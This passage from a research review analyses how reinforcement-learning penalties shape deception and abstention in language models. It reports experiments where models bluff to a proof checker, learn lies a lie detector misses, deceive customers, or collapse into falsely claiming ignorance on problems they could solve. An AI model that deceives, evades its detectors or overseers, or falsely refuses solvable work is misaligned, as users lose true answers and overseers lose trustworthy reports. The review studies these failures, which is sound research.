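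Direct comparisons with RLOO show the same contrast. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO at c = 0.4 ended up abstaining on every training problem, while GracefulRL reached 21% success with 58% abstention. In the puzzle game Minesweeper at c = 0.5, RLOO produced neither successes nor errors, while GracefulRL won 77.4% of games and lost 6.0%.

These results don't isolate the effect of training dynamics, because the logarithm also changes which policy is best. Suppose attempts at a problem succeed with a fixed probability q. Under the ordinary reward, the best policy always attempts the problem if q is above c and never does if q is below c. Under the logarithmic objective, the best policy attempts the problem at a rate of (1 − c)/(1 − q) when q is below c. For q = 0.5 and c = 0.8, that rate is 40%. Part of the gradual change may therefore come from the objective no longer being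 a weighted sum.

The new objective also needs enough attempts per update. In the maze at c = 0.8, GracefulRL collapsed into constant retreat with 16 or 32 attempts, but still sometimes succeeded with 64.

### From abstention to lying

The evidence so far concerns abstention and fallback, where most collapses are toward excessive caution. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report collapses in both directions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and let it refuse in its own words. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and refusals, and in these groups a refusal always has a positive advantage. With a batch size of 64, the model soon refused everything. With larger batches and the same reward, accuracy also dropped early, but less severely.

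In another experiment, they trained the model in two stages and varied only the first. The second stage's reward favoured refusing whenever none of the sampled answers was correct. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers, the model finished with 0% refusals, because it no longer produced any for the second stage to reinforce. When half of the first-stage data used the second-stage reward, the model finished with 40.6% refusals.

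The same mechanism could affect lying. Suppose lying gains 0.2 on 80% of prompts and 0.9 on the rest, and the model starts out equally likely to lie or be honest on every prompt. For any λ between 0.2 and 0.9, the best policy lies on 20% of prompts. But the average gain from lying is 0.34. If a shared parameter dominates the early updates, the model moves toward lying on every prompt when λ is below 0.34 and toward honesty on every prompt when λ is above it. None of these three groups tested this on deception, although Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiments come closer.

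The theorems are also narrower than the experiments. Che and colleagues prove their collapse-speed law for a four-parameter gate and extend it only to policies with separate parameters for answers and refusals. An ordinary language model uses the same parameters for both. Arora and colleagues prove their results for exact gradients, not for gradients estimated from samples. For real models, the evidence for this view comes mainly from the training runs.

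### Telling training dynamics from frontier geometry

If training dynamics cause the jump, the result at a fixed λ should depend on the starting model, the random seed or the optimizer. Such dependence isn't conclusive, because on a frontier that bends inward, an optimizer that makes small improvements can also end at either extreme, depending on where it starts. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher needs to find an intermediate policy and test it directly.

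| Test at a fixed λ | If an inward bend is the cause | If training dynamics are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compute R − λD for the intermediate policy | At least one extreme scores higher | The intermediate policy can score higher than both extremes |
| Start training from the intermediate policy | Training moves away from it | Training stays near it or improves on it |
| Continue a run that has reached an extreme | It stays there | It may eventually leave |
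| Keep the objective but use more samples per update | The same extremes remain | The collapse may disappear |

The first test is the most informative because it needs no further training and a single intermediate policy with the highest score rules out the geometric explanation at that penalty. The researcher can build an intermediate policy by fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour or by training with another objective. Measurement error also matters, because near the switching penalty the scores may differ by less than the noise in R and D.

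## Whether the switch happens at the penalty that payoffs predict

A developer can calculate before training where a model will switch from lying to honesty if the switch depends only on payoffs. But if training dynamics also matter, the same payoffs can produce an honest model in one run and a deceptive one in another. Bottman and Oblomkov test whether payoffs alone decide the outcome. They predict the switching point from a model's success rate before RL, then train the model with rewards on both sides of that point.

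### A sure payoff against an uncertain one

Their main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. The model reads facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. If it answers "derivable", it earns 1 with a valid proof and b = 0.6 without one. It earns the 0.6 even when the goal is underivable, because the program that checks proofs cannot distinguish a failed proof of a true claim from a bluff. If the model answers "underivable", it earns r when the program accepts its refutation and 0 otherwise.

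On an underivable goal, the model chooses between a bluff that always earns b and an honest attempt that earns r with probability p. The code task has the same structure: the answer "correct" earns b = 0.3, and a working counterexample earns r. Honest attempts earn more on average when pr is greater than b, so the predicted switch is at pr/b = 1.

GRPO's advantages lead to the same rule. Suppose a group of n replies to an underivable goal contains k bluffs and n − k honest attempts. The group's expected mean reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of reply gives

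A_bluff = ((n − k)/n)(b − pr)

A_honest = (k/n)(pr − b).

The two advantages always have opposite signs, and which one is positive depends only on whether pr exceeds b. When p = 0.77 and r = 0.737, pr/b is about 0.95. In a group of eight with two bluffs, a bluff then has an average advantage of about 0.02 and an honest attempt about −0.008. These advantages are small, but every group that contains both kinds of reply pushes toward bluffing on average.

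This derivation leaves out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as do all of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs. They calculate that the division would move the switch on one of their Datalog models to r = b, or pr/b = 0.77. When every attempt in a group is valid, the rewards differ only by r − b, and dividing by that small spread magnifies the push toward honesty. They did not test this prediction by training a model with the division.

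### From payoff ratio to penalty weight

If a developer could detect every bluff and subtract λ from its reward, honesty would get more reward once λ exceeded λ* = b − pr, which is about 0.03 with the payoffs above. λ* is the slope of the chord between always attempting (D = 0, R = pr) and always bluffing (D = 1, R = b). But the checker cannot identify bluffs on this task, so Bottman and Oblomkov change r instead. Raising r from 0.737 to about 0.78 would also make the two choices' rewards equal.

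The rule also covers the abstention reward that Mohamadi and colleagues use. Adding λ to its three payoffs changes no advantage, and leaves 1 + λ for a correct answer, λ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The sure payoff is now b = λ, and the uncertain one is r = 1 + λ. Setting p(1 + λ) = λ gives

λ* = p/(1 − p),

which is about 2.3 at p = 0.70. Che and colleagues require λ to exceed the same value for collapse.

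In this setting, raising λ above λ* makes the model falsely claim ignorance. Saying "I don't know" gives the sure payoff, so a collapsed model says it even on problems it could solve. Raising the penalty on a detectable bluff, by contrast, would make the model more honest.

### Results in seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on Datalog, one for proofs two levels deep and one for proofs of three. They also "sharpened" each model by first rewarding only valid proofs and refutations, which raised p. The other three conditions use two code models and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves grade-school math problems.

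The Datalog honesty score is the share of 400 held-out underivable goals that the model calls underivable under greedy decoding. A run survives if its last score is at least 60%, collapses if it is below 20%, and is undecided in between. The code score is the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, and the abstention score is the share of problems that it answers. For each side of the switch, the table gives the nearest ratio at which every run with a real checker had the same outcome.

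| Condition | p before RL | All runs collapse at pr/b = | All runs survive at pr/b = | Seeds at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2 and 4 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1 and 1 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1 and 2 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 | 3 at the upper end |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
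| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1 and 1 |
| Abstention, mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2 and 1 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The prediction has no fitted constants, yet four of the six complete brackets contain 1 and the other two lie just below it. On depth-2 Datalog, raising r from 0.621 to 0.831 increased the ratio from 0.80 to 1.07 and final honesty from 0% to 94–96%.

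The evidence for code is much weaker because its brackets span a factor of two and each end comes from one seed. All the models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and most runs lasted 100 or 160 steps, so the rule may not hold for larger models or open-ended tasks.

Collapsed models still represent internally whether a goal is derivable. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate derivable from underivable goals before RL. They applied it unchanged to ten collapsed depth-2 models. Given one goal of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time, although the models called nearly every goal derivable. This supports their description of the collapse as bluffing rather than lost knowledge.

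### Evidence from other experiments

The payoff rule has some independent theoretical support. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study two behaviours that earn equal rewards, one more reliably than the other. They prove that if the success rates stay fixed, the average GRPO updates converge to the more reliable behaviour whatever the starting policy. In their experiments on language models, a reward weight that was safe at one model size failed at another. The payoff rule would predict this if the two models had different success rates.

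The sign of the push at the start of training can also predict whether reward hacking will stop. It did so in 33 of 39 runs in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but the size of the push did not rank the paper's methods correctly.

The maze network of Arora and colleagues also fits the rule, because it switched to always retreating near the point where the reward for retreating equalled its initial success rate.

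They also tried to prevent the switch on mathematics problems by setting the reward for abstaining at a fixed fraction, at most 0.8, of the model's current success rate. This keeps the average payoff for answering above the payoff for abstaining, so the rule predicts that abstention will disappear. It did in both models tested, though the rule does not predict how long this takes. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, abstention fell below 0.5% around step 260. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it first rose to about 30% and then fell below 0.5% around step 850.

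### Same average pay, different outcomes

The payoff rule uses the success rate before RL, but practice can raise that rate. To isolate the effect of practice, Bottman and Oblomkov compare the checker with a lottery, which gives a reward of r for an honest verdict with probability p, whether or not the refutation is valid. Both give the same average reward at the start, but writing better refutations raises the reward only under the checker.

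At pr/b = 0.95, the payoff rule predicts collapse under both the checker and the lottery rewards. All four depth-2 runs with the lottery collapsed, but all four with the checker recovered.

| Seed | Lowest honesty with the checker | Honesty with the checker after 160 steps | Honesty with the lottery after 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 85% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 68% | 1% |
| 3 | 48% | 78% | 0% |
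| 4 | 39% | 83% | 0% |

Bottman and Oblomkov describe these runs as a race. Bluffing has the advantage at first, so honest attempts become rarer. But the checker also improves the remaining attempts, and once their success rate passes b/r, about 0.81 here, honesty has the advantage. If saturation has nearly eliminated honest attempts by then, too few remain to reinforce. In the recovering runs, the success rate on new goals rose from 0.77 to 0.86–0.87, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to 1.06–1.07.

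By the end of training, the model's attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than before RL. About 11 points of this improvement came from writing better refutations, and only about 1 came from attempting easier goals.

In nine matched pairs of runs below the predicted switch, five of the runs with the checker survived, two collapsed and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. At a ratio of 1.07, however, the depth-2 lottery run survived with 87% honesty, so a model does not need to improve when honesty already earns more reward.

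Chance affects the outcome most in a narrow range of ratios below 1. At a ratio of 0.93, one depth-2 run with the checker was 76% honest after 100 steps and another was 35% honest. The two runs looked alike through step 30. Honesty then fell faster in the run that ended at 76%, before recovering.

Bottman and Oblomkov also built a simulation of the race and fitted it to runs at other ratios. It predicted that runs with the checker would have no chance of surviving at 0.80 (zero of three survived), a 15–59% chance at 0.93 (one of two) and a near-certain chance at 0.95 (four of four). For the depth-3 model at 0.92, they recorded a prediction before the runs finished that each run with the checker had a 4–13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker survived, and all three lottery runs collapsed. The simulation therefore predicts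 the odds fairly well, but not which seeds will survive.

### Why honesty can fall before it rises

Honesty does not rise from the start when the ratio is slightly above 1, because training on derivable goals and training on underivable goals affect each other. As the model learns to stop answering "underivable" on derivable goals, it also gives that answer less often on underivable goals, where it is honest.

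Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s(W_o c)/(W_t b).

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted toward prompts on which the model still gives both verdicts. If h is the probability of the verdict "underivable" or "buggy", each prompt has weight h(1 − h), which is largest at h = 1/2. W_t is the sum of these weights over prompts where that verdict is right, and W_o is the sum over prompts where it is wrong. On those last prompts, c is how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one.

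The coupling s measures how much training on one kind of prompt changes verdicts on the other. It is 0 if the model adjusts its verdicts on the two kinds separately and 1 if an update moves both equally. For the Qwen coder, s is 0.89, W_o/W_t is 1.04 and c equals b, so κ is about 0.92. Honesty rises from the first step only if pr/b exceeds about 2.1, where p is the plain success rate.

The correction shrinks as the model's verdicts on the other prompts settle. On depth-2 Datalog, 1 + κ starts at about 3.7 and falls to p̃r/b within 11–18 steps in runs with ratios between 1.07 and 1.6. Honesty starts to rise only at steps 29–34, partly because the optimizer averages new gradients with earlier ones that pushed the model toward bluffing.

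The resulting dip in honesty is mild on depth-2 Datalog. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94% at the first evaluations, then returned to 94–98%. The dip is severe on code, as the Qwen coder's results show.

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy at step 10 | At step 40 | At step 100 | Correct programs called correct at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
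| 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 45% |

Before RL, this model called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct. At step 40, the runs at ratios of 0.95 and 1.25 looked equally collapsed, but by step 100 the run at 1.25 was recovering. Phi-3.5-mini also fell to 7% at a ratio of 1.25 and reached 49% only after 200 steps. The finding that no run above 1 ended collapsed therefore depends on training long enough, and a developer who stopped at step 40 would have concluded that the switch happens at a higher ratio than it does.

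To test whether correct programs cause the dip, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder on buggy programs alone at a ratio of 1.25. By step 10 it called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy. Both effects match the prediction, though this was a single run.

### When the honest verdict pays too much

The same coupling limits how far a developer can raise the reward for finding bugs. Training on buggy programs pushes the model toward saying "buggy", and if the reward is large enough, the model also starts calling correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov predict from the measured couplings that this begins at a ratio of about 2.15–2.2 on code.

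The runs fit this prediction. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, close to their rates before RL. At a ratio of 3, those figures were 45% and 52%, so the models called about half of correct programs buggy. The share of buggy programs they called buggy rose to 93% and 87%. A developer who measured honesty only on buggy programs would see an improvement and miss the errors on correct programs.

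On Datalog, raising the ratio to 3 lowered accuracy on derivable goals by only a point or two. A valid proof of such a goal earns 1, more than the 0.6 for a bluff, so the payoffs give a stronger incentive to keep the right verdict.

### Generous, then cut

The race suggests a training schedule. A developer can first give a large reward for valid refutations, which raises the model's success rate and settles its other verdicts, and then cut the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that the model will remain honest if the new ratio, calculated with its current success rate, exceeds 1.

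One model trained on depth-2 Datalog for 100 steps at a ratio of 3. The ratio was then cut to 0.95, as calculated from the original success rate. The success rate had risen to about 0.87 by then, so the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. Models that trained at 0.95 from the start all fell below 50% honesty before recovering.

The result at depth 3 is stronger. The generous phase, 200 steps of sharpening in which bluffs earned nothing, raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained both the sharpened and the original model at r/b = 1.39, with three seeds each.

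| Starting model | pr/b at the start | Honesty at the start | Lowest honesty | Honesty after 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 94% | 4–15% | 20–47% |
| Sharpened | 1.07 | 97% | 67–80% | 78–82% |

The two models started almost equally honest and received the same rewards, so their different histories explain the gap. But the experiment does not separate the effects of sharpening's two benefits, a higher success rate and settled verdicts on derivable goals. All three sharpened runs also began from the same sharpened model, so they do not show how much the outcome of the sharpening phase varies.

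The criterion for cutting the reward may be stricter than necessary. In one depth-2 run, the generous phase used the lottery, which left the success rate at 0.76. After the cut, the model trained with the checker at an actual ratio of 0.93. Honesty fell to 29%, then rose to 83% by the end.

### How the four explanations fare

The switch near pr/b = 1 fits the geometric and random-choice explanations equally well, since both place it at the slope of the chord. The task does not require the frontier to bend inward, because at a fixed success rate any mixture of bluffs and honest attempts lies on the straight line between the two. These experiments therefore show that a large jump can occur without an inward bend in the frontier.

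These runs provide little evidence about strong regularization, because they all used β = 0.001. At a ratio of 0.95, the average gain from bluffing is about 0.03, or 30 times β, so the KL term barely changes which policy is best.

The results count against the idea that varied prompts are enough to smooth the change. In five depth-2 runs with ratios of 1.07–1.6, honest attempts had a lower payoff than bluffing on 14–21% of underivable prompts, because the model's success rate on them was too low. If the model had responded to each prompt's own payoff, honesty would have fallen only on those prompts, but it fell and recovered on the others at the same time. Couplings near 1 help explain this and match the shared parameters that Che and colleagues require for collapse.

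Training dynamics best explain the differences between the checker and the lottery, between seeds at 0.93, and between the two histories at depth 3. In the last case, the original model's success rate also rose, to 0.76–0.78 on new goals, which made honest attempts score higher than bluffs. But all three runs still bluffed on more than half of underivable goals after 160 steps, so they ended with a policy that scored lower than their skill allowed. Two of them had regained more than 30 percentage points from their lowest scores, which suggests they were recovering slowly rather than permanently stuck.

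## Whether measured honesty changes gradually or abruptly

Payoffs roughly predict where a model turns from honesty to deception, but the four explanations differ on how abrupt the change should be. The best policy switches all at once if the gain from lying is the same on every prompt, and gradually if the gain varies or a strong KL term applies. Researchers can test this with a sweep, training a separate model at each of several penalties and comparing how often each one deceives. Of two such sweeps, one showed an abrupt change and the other a gradual one.

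### A gradual change on mathematics

Mohamadi and colleagues tried a range of values for λ, the penalty for wrong answers in their abstention reward. For mathematics, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 competition problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. They then sampled 16 replies to each of 2,538 other problems.

| λ | Confidence threshold λ/(1 + λ) | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Correct answers lost per wrong answer avoided, relative to the row above |
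|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | |
| 1 | 50% | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 7.6 |

Wrong answers fall at every step, and no step takes the model from one extreme to the other. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the slope of the line between neighbouring models. If each model were the best one for its own penalty, each slope would lie between the two models' penalties. Three of the four slopes do. The exception is the slope of 9.2 between λ = 1 and λ = 2, where wrong answers differ by only 0.20 percentage points. The λ = 2 model lies 0.7 points below the line joining its neighbours, a gap small enough to come from chance differences between training runs. Apart from that gap, the measured frontier bows outward.

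The results also fit the confidence threshold. Raising λ from 5 to 10 should make the model abstain on problems where its chance of being right is between 83% and 91%. If the two models are otherwise alike, about 88% of the additional answers that the λ = 10 model withheld would have been correct. Many MATH problems seem to fall in this range, which would explain why abstention rises by 21 points while the threshold rises by only 8.

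A second experiment on the same problems shows that the curve can be flat and then steep without any change in the policy that produces the answers, depending on how the model's stated confidences are spread. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model to state its confidence in each answer, then withheld every answer below the threshold for a given penalty λ. The model abstained on 13.2% of replies at λ = 2, 13.3% at λ = 5 and 54.7% at λ = 10. The researchers did not retrain the model between penalties, so the 41-point jump comes entirely from answers with stated confidence between 83% and 91%.

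### Sharper changes on logic puzzles

The same reward produced larger steps on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes five to seven islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the model must work out which is which. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles at λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Wrong answers fell from about 15% at λ = 0 to below 2% at λ = 1 and all higher penalties. At λ = 20 the model abstained on every puzzle.

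Under a penalty of λ = 20, total abstention scores 0 per puzzle, the model trained at λ = 10 scores 0.559, and the model trained at λ = 0, which almost always answers, scores −2.36. An intermediate policy therefore beats both extremes, which rules out an inward bend in the frontier as the cause of the collapse to total abstention. Training at λ = 20 failed to find a better policy that a model of the same size could follow.

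The λ = 10 run nearly collapsed too. Around step 80 it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 this fell to 10%, while abstention on the harder puzzles stayed above 95%. The runs lasted 312 steps, so a longer run at λ = 20 might also have recovered. The reward for formatting may have made the early collapse worse. Before training, the model ran out of space on about 90% of the harder puzzles and 25% of the easier ones. An unfinished reply was penalised 1.5λ points, or 30 at λ = 20, so updates strongly favoured abstention before the model had learned to finish its answers.

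Even on a single puzzle, the model does not always switch from answering to abstaining at one penalty. On one hard puzzle, it never abstained at λ = 0, abstained in 70.3% of attempts at λ = 1 and abstained every time at λ = 5. The KL term cannot explain this, because Mohamadi and colleagues turned it off for the puzzles. More likely, the model decides whether to answer only after reasoning for a while, and some attempts go better than others. Its chance of being right then varies between attempts at the same puzzle as well as between puzzles, which spreads the change over a wider range of penalties.

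### When total abstention is the right answer

Medical questions produced the smoothest sweep. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice questions and measured coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

| λ | Coverage | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Accuracy on the questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 49.91% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 53.76% | 21.87% | 59.3% |
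| 2 | 21.06% | 5.17% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 7.25% | 0.94% | 87.0% |

From one row to the next, the number of correct answers lost per wrong answer avoided rises from 0.65 to 0.96 to 2.3, so this frontier bows outward throughout.

At λ = 10 the model abstained on 99.6% of questions, but here the payoffs favour abstaining. The λ = 5 model is correct on about 6.3% of all questions and wrong on 0.94%, so under a penalty of 10 it would score about −0.03, compared with 0 for always abstaining. Answering at that penalty is worthwhile only above 91% confidence, which is higher than the accuracy of any model in the table. The medical and puzzle sweeps both end in near-total abstention, the first because the questions are too hard for the model and the second because training went wrong. Scoring the model from a neighbouring λ at the same penalty distinguishes the two cases, but the abstention rate alone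 does not.

### Detection as a penalty on lying

Cundy and Gleave studied outright lies and changed the penalty indirectly. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which an assistant has information it might want to hide, such as an app having recommended unsuitable content to children. Each conversation has a truthful reply and a deceptive one. A lie detector uses the model's internal activations to flag some of the deceptive replies. The labelling scheme gives 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it flags.

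Suppose the detector flags a share q of all lies, its detection rate. A lie then earns, on average,

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q.

This has the form R − λD, with a task reward of 2 for lying, 1 for honesty and a penalty weight of λ = 3q. Lying and honesty score equally when 2 − 3q = 1, so q = 1/3. By this naive calculation, a model should lie if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies and otherwise tell the truth.

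The observed switch came at a much higher detection rate than the naive calculation predicts. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and found that its deception rate rose to over 85% when the detection rate was below about 75%. One model trained with 95% detection lied in 8% of its replies, and another trained with 57% detection lied in 93%. The calculation fails because it uses the detection rate for lies in the dataset. Training changes which lies the model tells, and the detector catches a smaller share of those, so the model is penalized less than the calculation assumes.

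The location of the switch is uncertain. Cundy and Gleave variously place it at detection rates of about 60%, 70% and 75%, partly because they used two kinds of reward model (the model that scores replies during RL). These rates correspond to λ between 1.8 and 2.25, compared with the predicted 1. They also could not reliably set the detection rate below 50–60%, because they chose the detector's threshold using only about 300 examples. The sweep therefore shows that models lied where the naive rule predicts honesty, but it never reaches the rule's predicted switch at q = 1/3.

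This abrupt change probably reflects which policy training finds, rather than a jump between two optimal policies. Cundy and Gleave point out that their scheme leaves an incentive to lie, because a policy whose lies go undetected still earns 2 per reply and an honest one earns 1. If such a policy exists at every detection rate in the sweep, it always earns a higher reward from the labels than an honest policy, leaving aside the KL term, and the detection rate mainly affects whether training finds it.

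Measurements of the reward model support this reading. With the version trained directly on the numerical rewards, the deception rate rose from about 25% at 88% detection to about 90% at 70% detection. Over the same range, the share of undetected lies that the reward model scored correctly rose only from about 35% to 55%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this improvement alone could explain a nearly fourfold rise in lying. A moderate change in the training signal seems to have produced a much larger change in behaviour, as expected under the fourth explanation.

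### The same labels with another algorithm

Cundy and Gleave also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other, without sampling new replies from the model. Deception rose smoothly as the detection rate fell, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. A DPO model trained at an 82% detection rate lied in 15% of its replies.

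The curve is smooth partly because of how the preference labels are made. The scheme turns rewards into noisy preferences, so an undetected lie beats the truth in about 73% of pairs and a detected lie in about 12%. As q rises, the overall share of pairs that the lie wins falls linearly between these values. DPO's deception rate followed this kind of gradual trend much more closely than GRPO's did.

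Both algorithms started from the same model and used the same prompts and preference labels, so the shape of the frontier cannot by itself explain why one curve is steep and the other smooth. But the DPO result doesn't show that the best policy changes gradually. DPO trained only on fixed pairs of replies, which may have kept it far from the highest-scoring policy.

The strength of the KL term, β, mattered as much as the detection rate. With detection near 70%, GRPO's deception rate approached zero as β increased, but at β below 0.05 about 90% of replies were undetected lies. With detection near 90%, changing β had much less effect. Training with the same detector can therefore produce an honest or a deceptive model depending on β, and the switch near 75% detection was found at the default β = 0.1. For DPO, tested at about 90% detection, β made no significant difference.

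The steep curve appeared with a KL term at β = 0.1, so these results don't show that a KL term of that strength makes the change gradual.

### Larger models and a shallower curve

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. At a 99% detection rate, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Deception again rose as the detection rate fell, but less steeply than in the 2025 experiment.

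Hollinsworth and colleagues think two training changes contributed most to the difference. They trained the reward model for two passes through the data instead of four, and they continually adjusted β to keep the KL divergence from the reference near 0.15. The earlier sweep fixed β and let the divergence vary. Holding the divergence near a target limits how far any run can move from the reference, so it can flatten a curve regardless of the frontier's shape.

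A fixed divergence also makes the reference model more important. Across the experiments, the reference model's rate of undetected deception predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. Part of any curve may therefore be due to the model that RL started from rather than to the penalty.

The judge's instructions can also change the steepness of a measured deception curve as well as its height, because they affect the scores of some policies more than others. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the same judge model two sets of instructions for grading 200 replies from a policy trained at 70% detection. The judge labelled 57.5% of the replies deceptive under the 2025 instructions and 74.0% under newer ones that also cover misleading omissions. For the original, untrained model, the gap was much smaller, with 23.5% labelled deceptive under the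 2025 instructions and 30.0% under the newer ones.

### Rewards that barely change deception

Training can also leave deception almost unchanged. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents on cases where a customer is owed something, such as a refund. The test first confirms that the agent can state what the customer is owed, then gives the agent a private business reason to deny the claim. Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B made false claims in 51% of these cases.

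Fine-tuning the model on its own dialogues that ended with the customer getting what they were owed cut the deception rate to 40%. No other reward or training method produced a statistically clear change in how often the model lied. Reversing the reward in GRPO changed the rate by only four points, from 53% when rewarding the company's preferred outcome to 49% when rewarding the outcome owed to the customer.

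This flat response is weak evidence about the frontier. GRPO ran for only 50 steps, and its reward depended on how the dialogue ended, not on whether the agent lied. Before training, only 10% of dialogues ended as the company preferred, so training had few such outcomes to reinforce. The experiment also compares two opposite rewards rather than a range of penalties, and it could miss an abrupt change that requires longer training or a larger incentive.

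### Why the sweeps differ

The KL term does not explain why the abstention sweeps are more gradual than the GRPO sweep on lies. The puzzle models abstained selectively without a KL term, while Cundy and Gleave found a steep switch with one at β = 0.1.

Differences between prompts explain the contrast better. A model's chance of solving a problem varies widely between problems, so each increase in λ makes it stop answering a different group of them. In DolusChat, every conversation has the same three rewards, so the naive calculation gives the same switching point for all of them. Some lies are easier to detect than others, which should make the switch slightly more gradual.

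The algorithms also differ. Cundy and Gleave normalize advantages within each group, which in standard GRPO includes dividing by the standard deviation, a step that can restore a jump. Mohamadi and colleagues omit that division. The two experiments also reward different kinds of honesty, and only the first can check every answer against a known solution. No experiment changes these features one at a time, so varied prompts remain a plausible but undemonstrated explanation.

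### Reading the shape of a sweep

Measured honesty can change abruptly even when the frontier does not bend inward. In the naive version of the lie-detector experiment, a model that mixes truths and lies has a straight frontier, R = 1 + D. Its penalized score is 1 + (1 − 3q)D, so the best policy jumps from complete deception to complete honesty as q rises past 1/3.

A gradual curve is more informative about the frontier than an abrupt one, but only if each run came close to the best policy for its penalty. Then every intermediate policy maximizes some weighted sum, so none lies on a non-convex part of the frontier. The medical and MATH sweeps come close to meeting this condition, because nearly all the slopes between neighboring points fall between the penalties used for those points.

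A curve can also be nearly flat because the model responds weakly to a λ stated in its prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a randomly chosen λ written into each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the stated penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately. They also tested 11 existing models on medical exam questions, and none ever abstained, even when the prompt stated a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer. These curves show how the models respond to instructions, but they don't show which policies training could produce.

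The abstention sweeps test so few penalty values that they could miss a jump or make a gradual change look like one. In the puzzle experiment, most of the fall in wrong answers happens between λ = 0 and λ = 1, with no runs in between. The published results fit either a steady decline over that range or a sudden drop at, say, λ = 0.4. The MATH sweep has a similar gap between λ = 5 and λ = 10, where abstention rises from 13% to 34%.

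The model's confidence threshold rises more slowly as λ increases. Going from 0 to 1 raises the threshold by 50 percentage points, while going from 5 to 10 raises it by 8. A plot against λ therefore compresses most of the change in the threshold into its left edge, which can make a gradual response look abrupt. Plotting against the threshold corrects this, and a true jump would still appear.

Averaging can hide a jump too. If half the runs at some penalty end completely honest and the other half completely deceptive, their mean deception rate is 50%, even though no run produced a partly honest model. Grouping nearby penalties has the same effect when a group includes penalties on both sides of the jump. Cundy and Gleave group detection rates into bins 5 points wide, each covering a range of 0.15 in λ, so a jump inside a bin would appear as an intermediate deception rate. Plotting every run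 at its own penalty avoids both problems.

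## Whether other training objectives can hold an intermediate policy

If deception falls from almost 1 to almost 0 between two neighbouring penalties, a developer who wants complete honesty can use the higher one. Other training objectives are worth the effort only if the developer would prefer a policy between the extremes, which depends on how they value honesty and how well they can measure it.

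### Whether the middle is worth reaching

If any deception is unacceptable, the jump straight to the honest policy is welcome, and λ need only be safely above the switching penalty λ*. For the made-up sales assistant, λ* is 0.5, and the honest policy is best at both λ = 1 and λ = 10. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should impose a non-negotiable requirement as an explicit limit instead of trading it off in a weighted sum. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. A language model that should never give unsafe replies may then give a few in return for slightly more helpfulness. They accept that penalties can suit softer preferences, so part of the disagreement is about whether honesty is a non-negotiable requirement or a softer preference.

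A developer who takes the strict view still has to find λ* by experiment, because a simple calculation underestimated it in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector runs.

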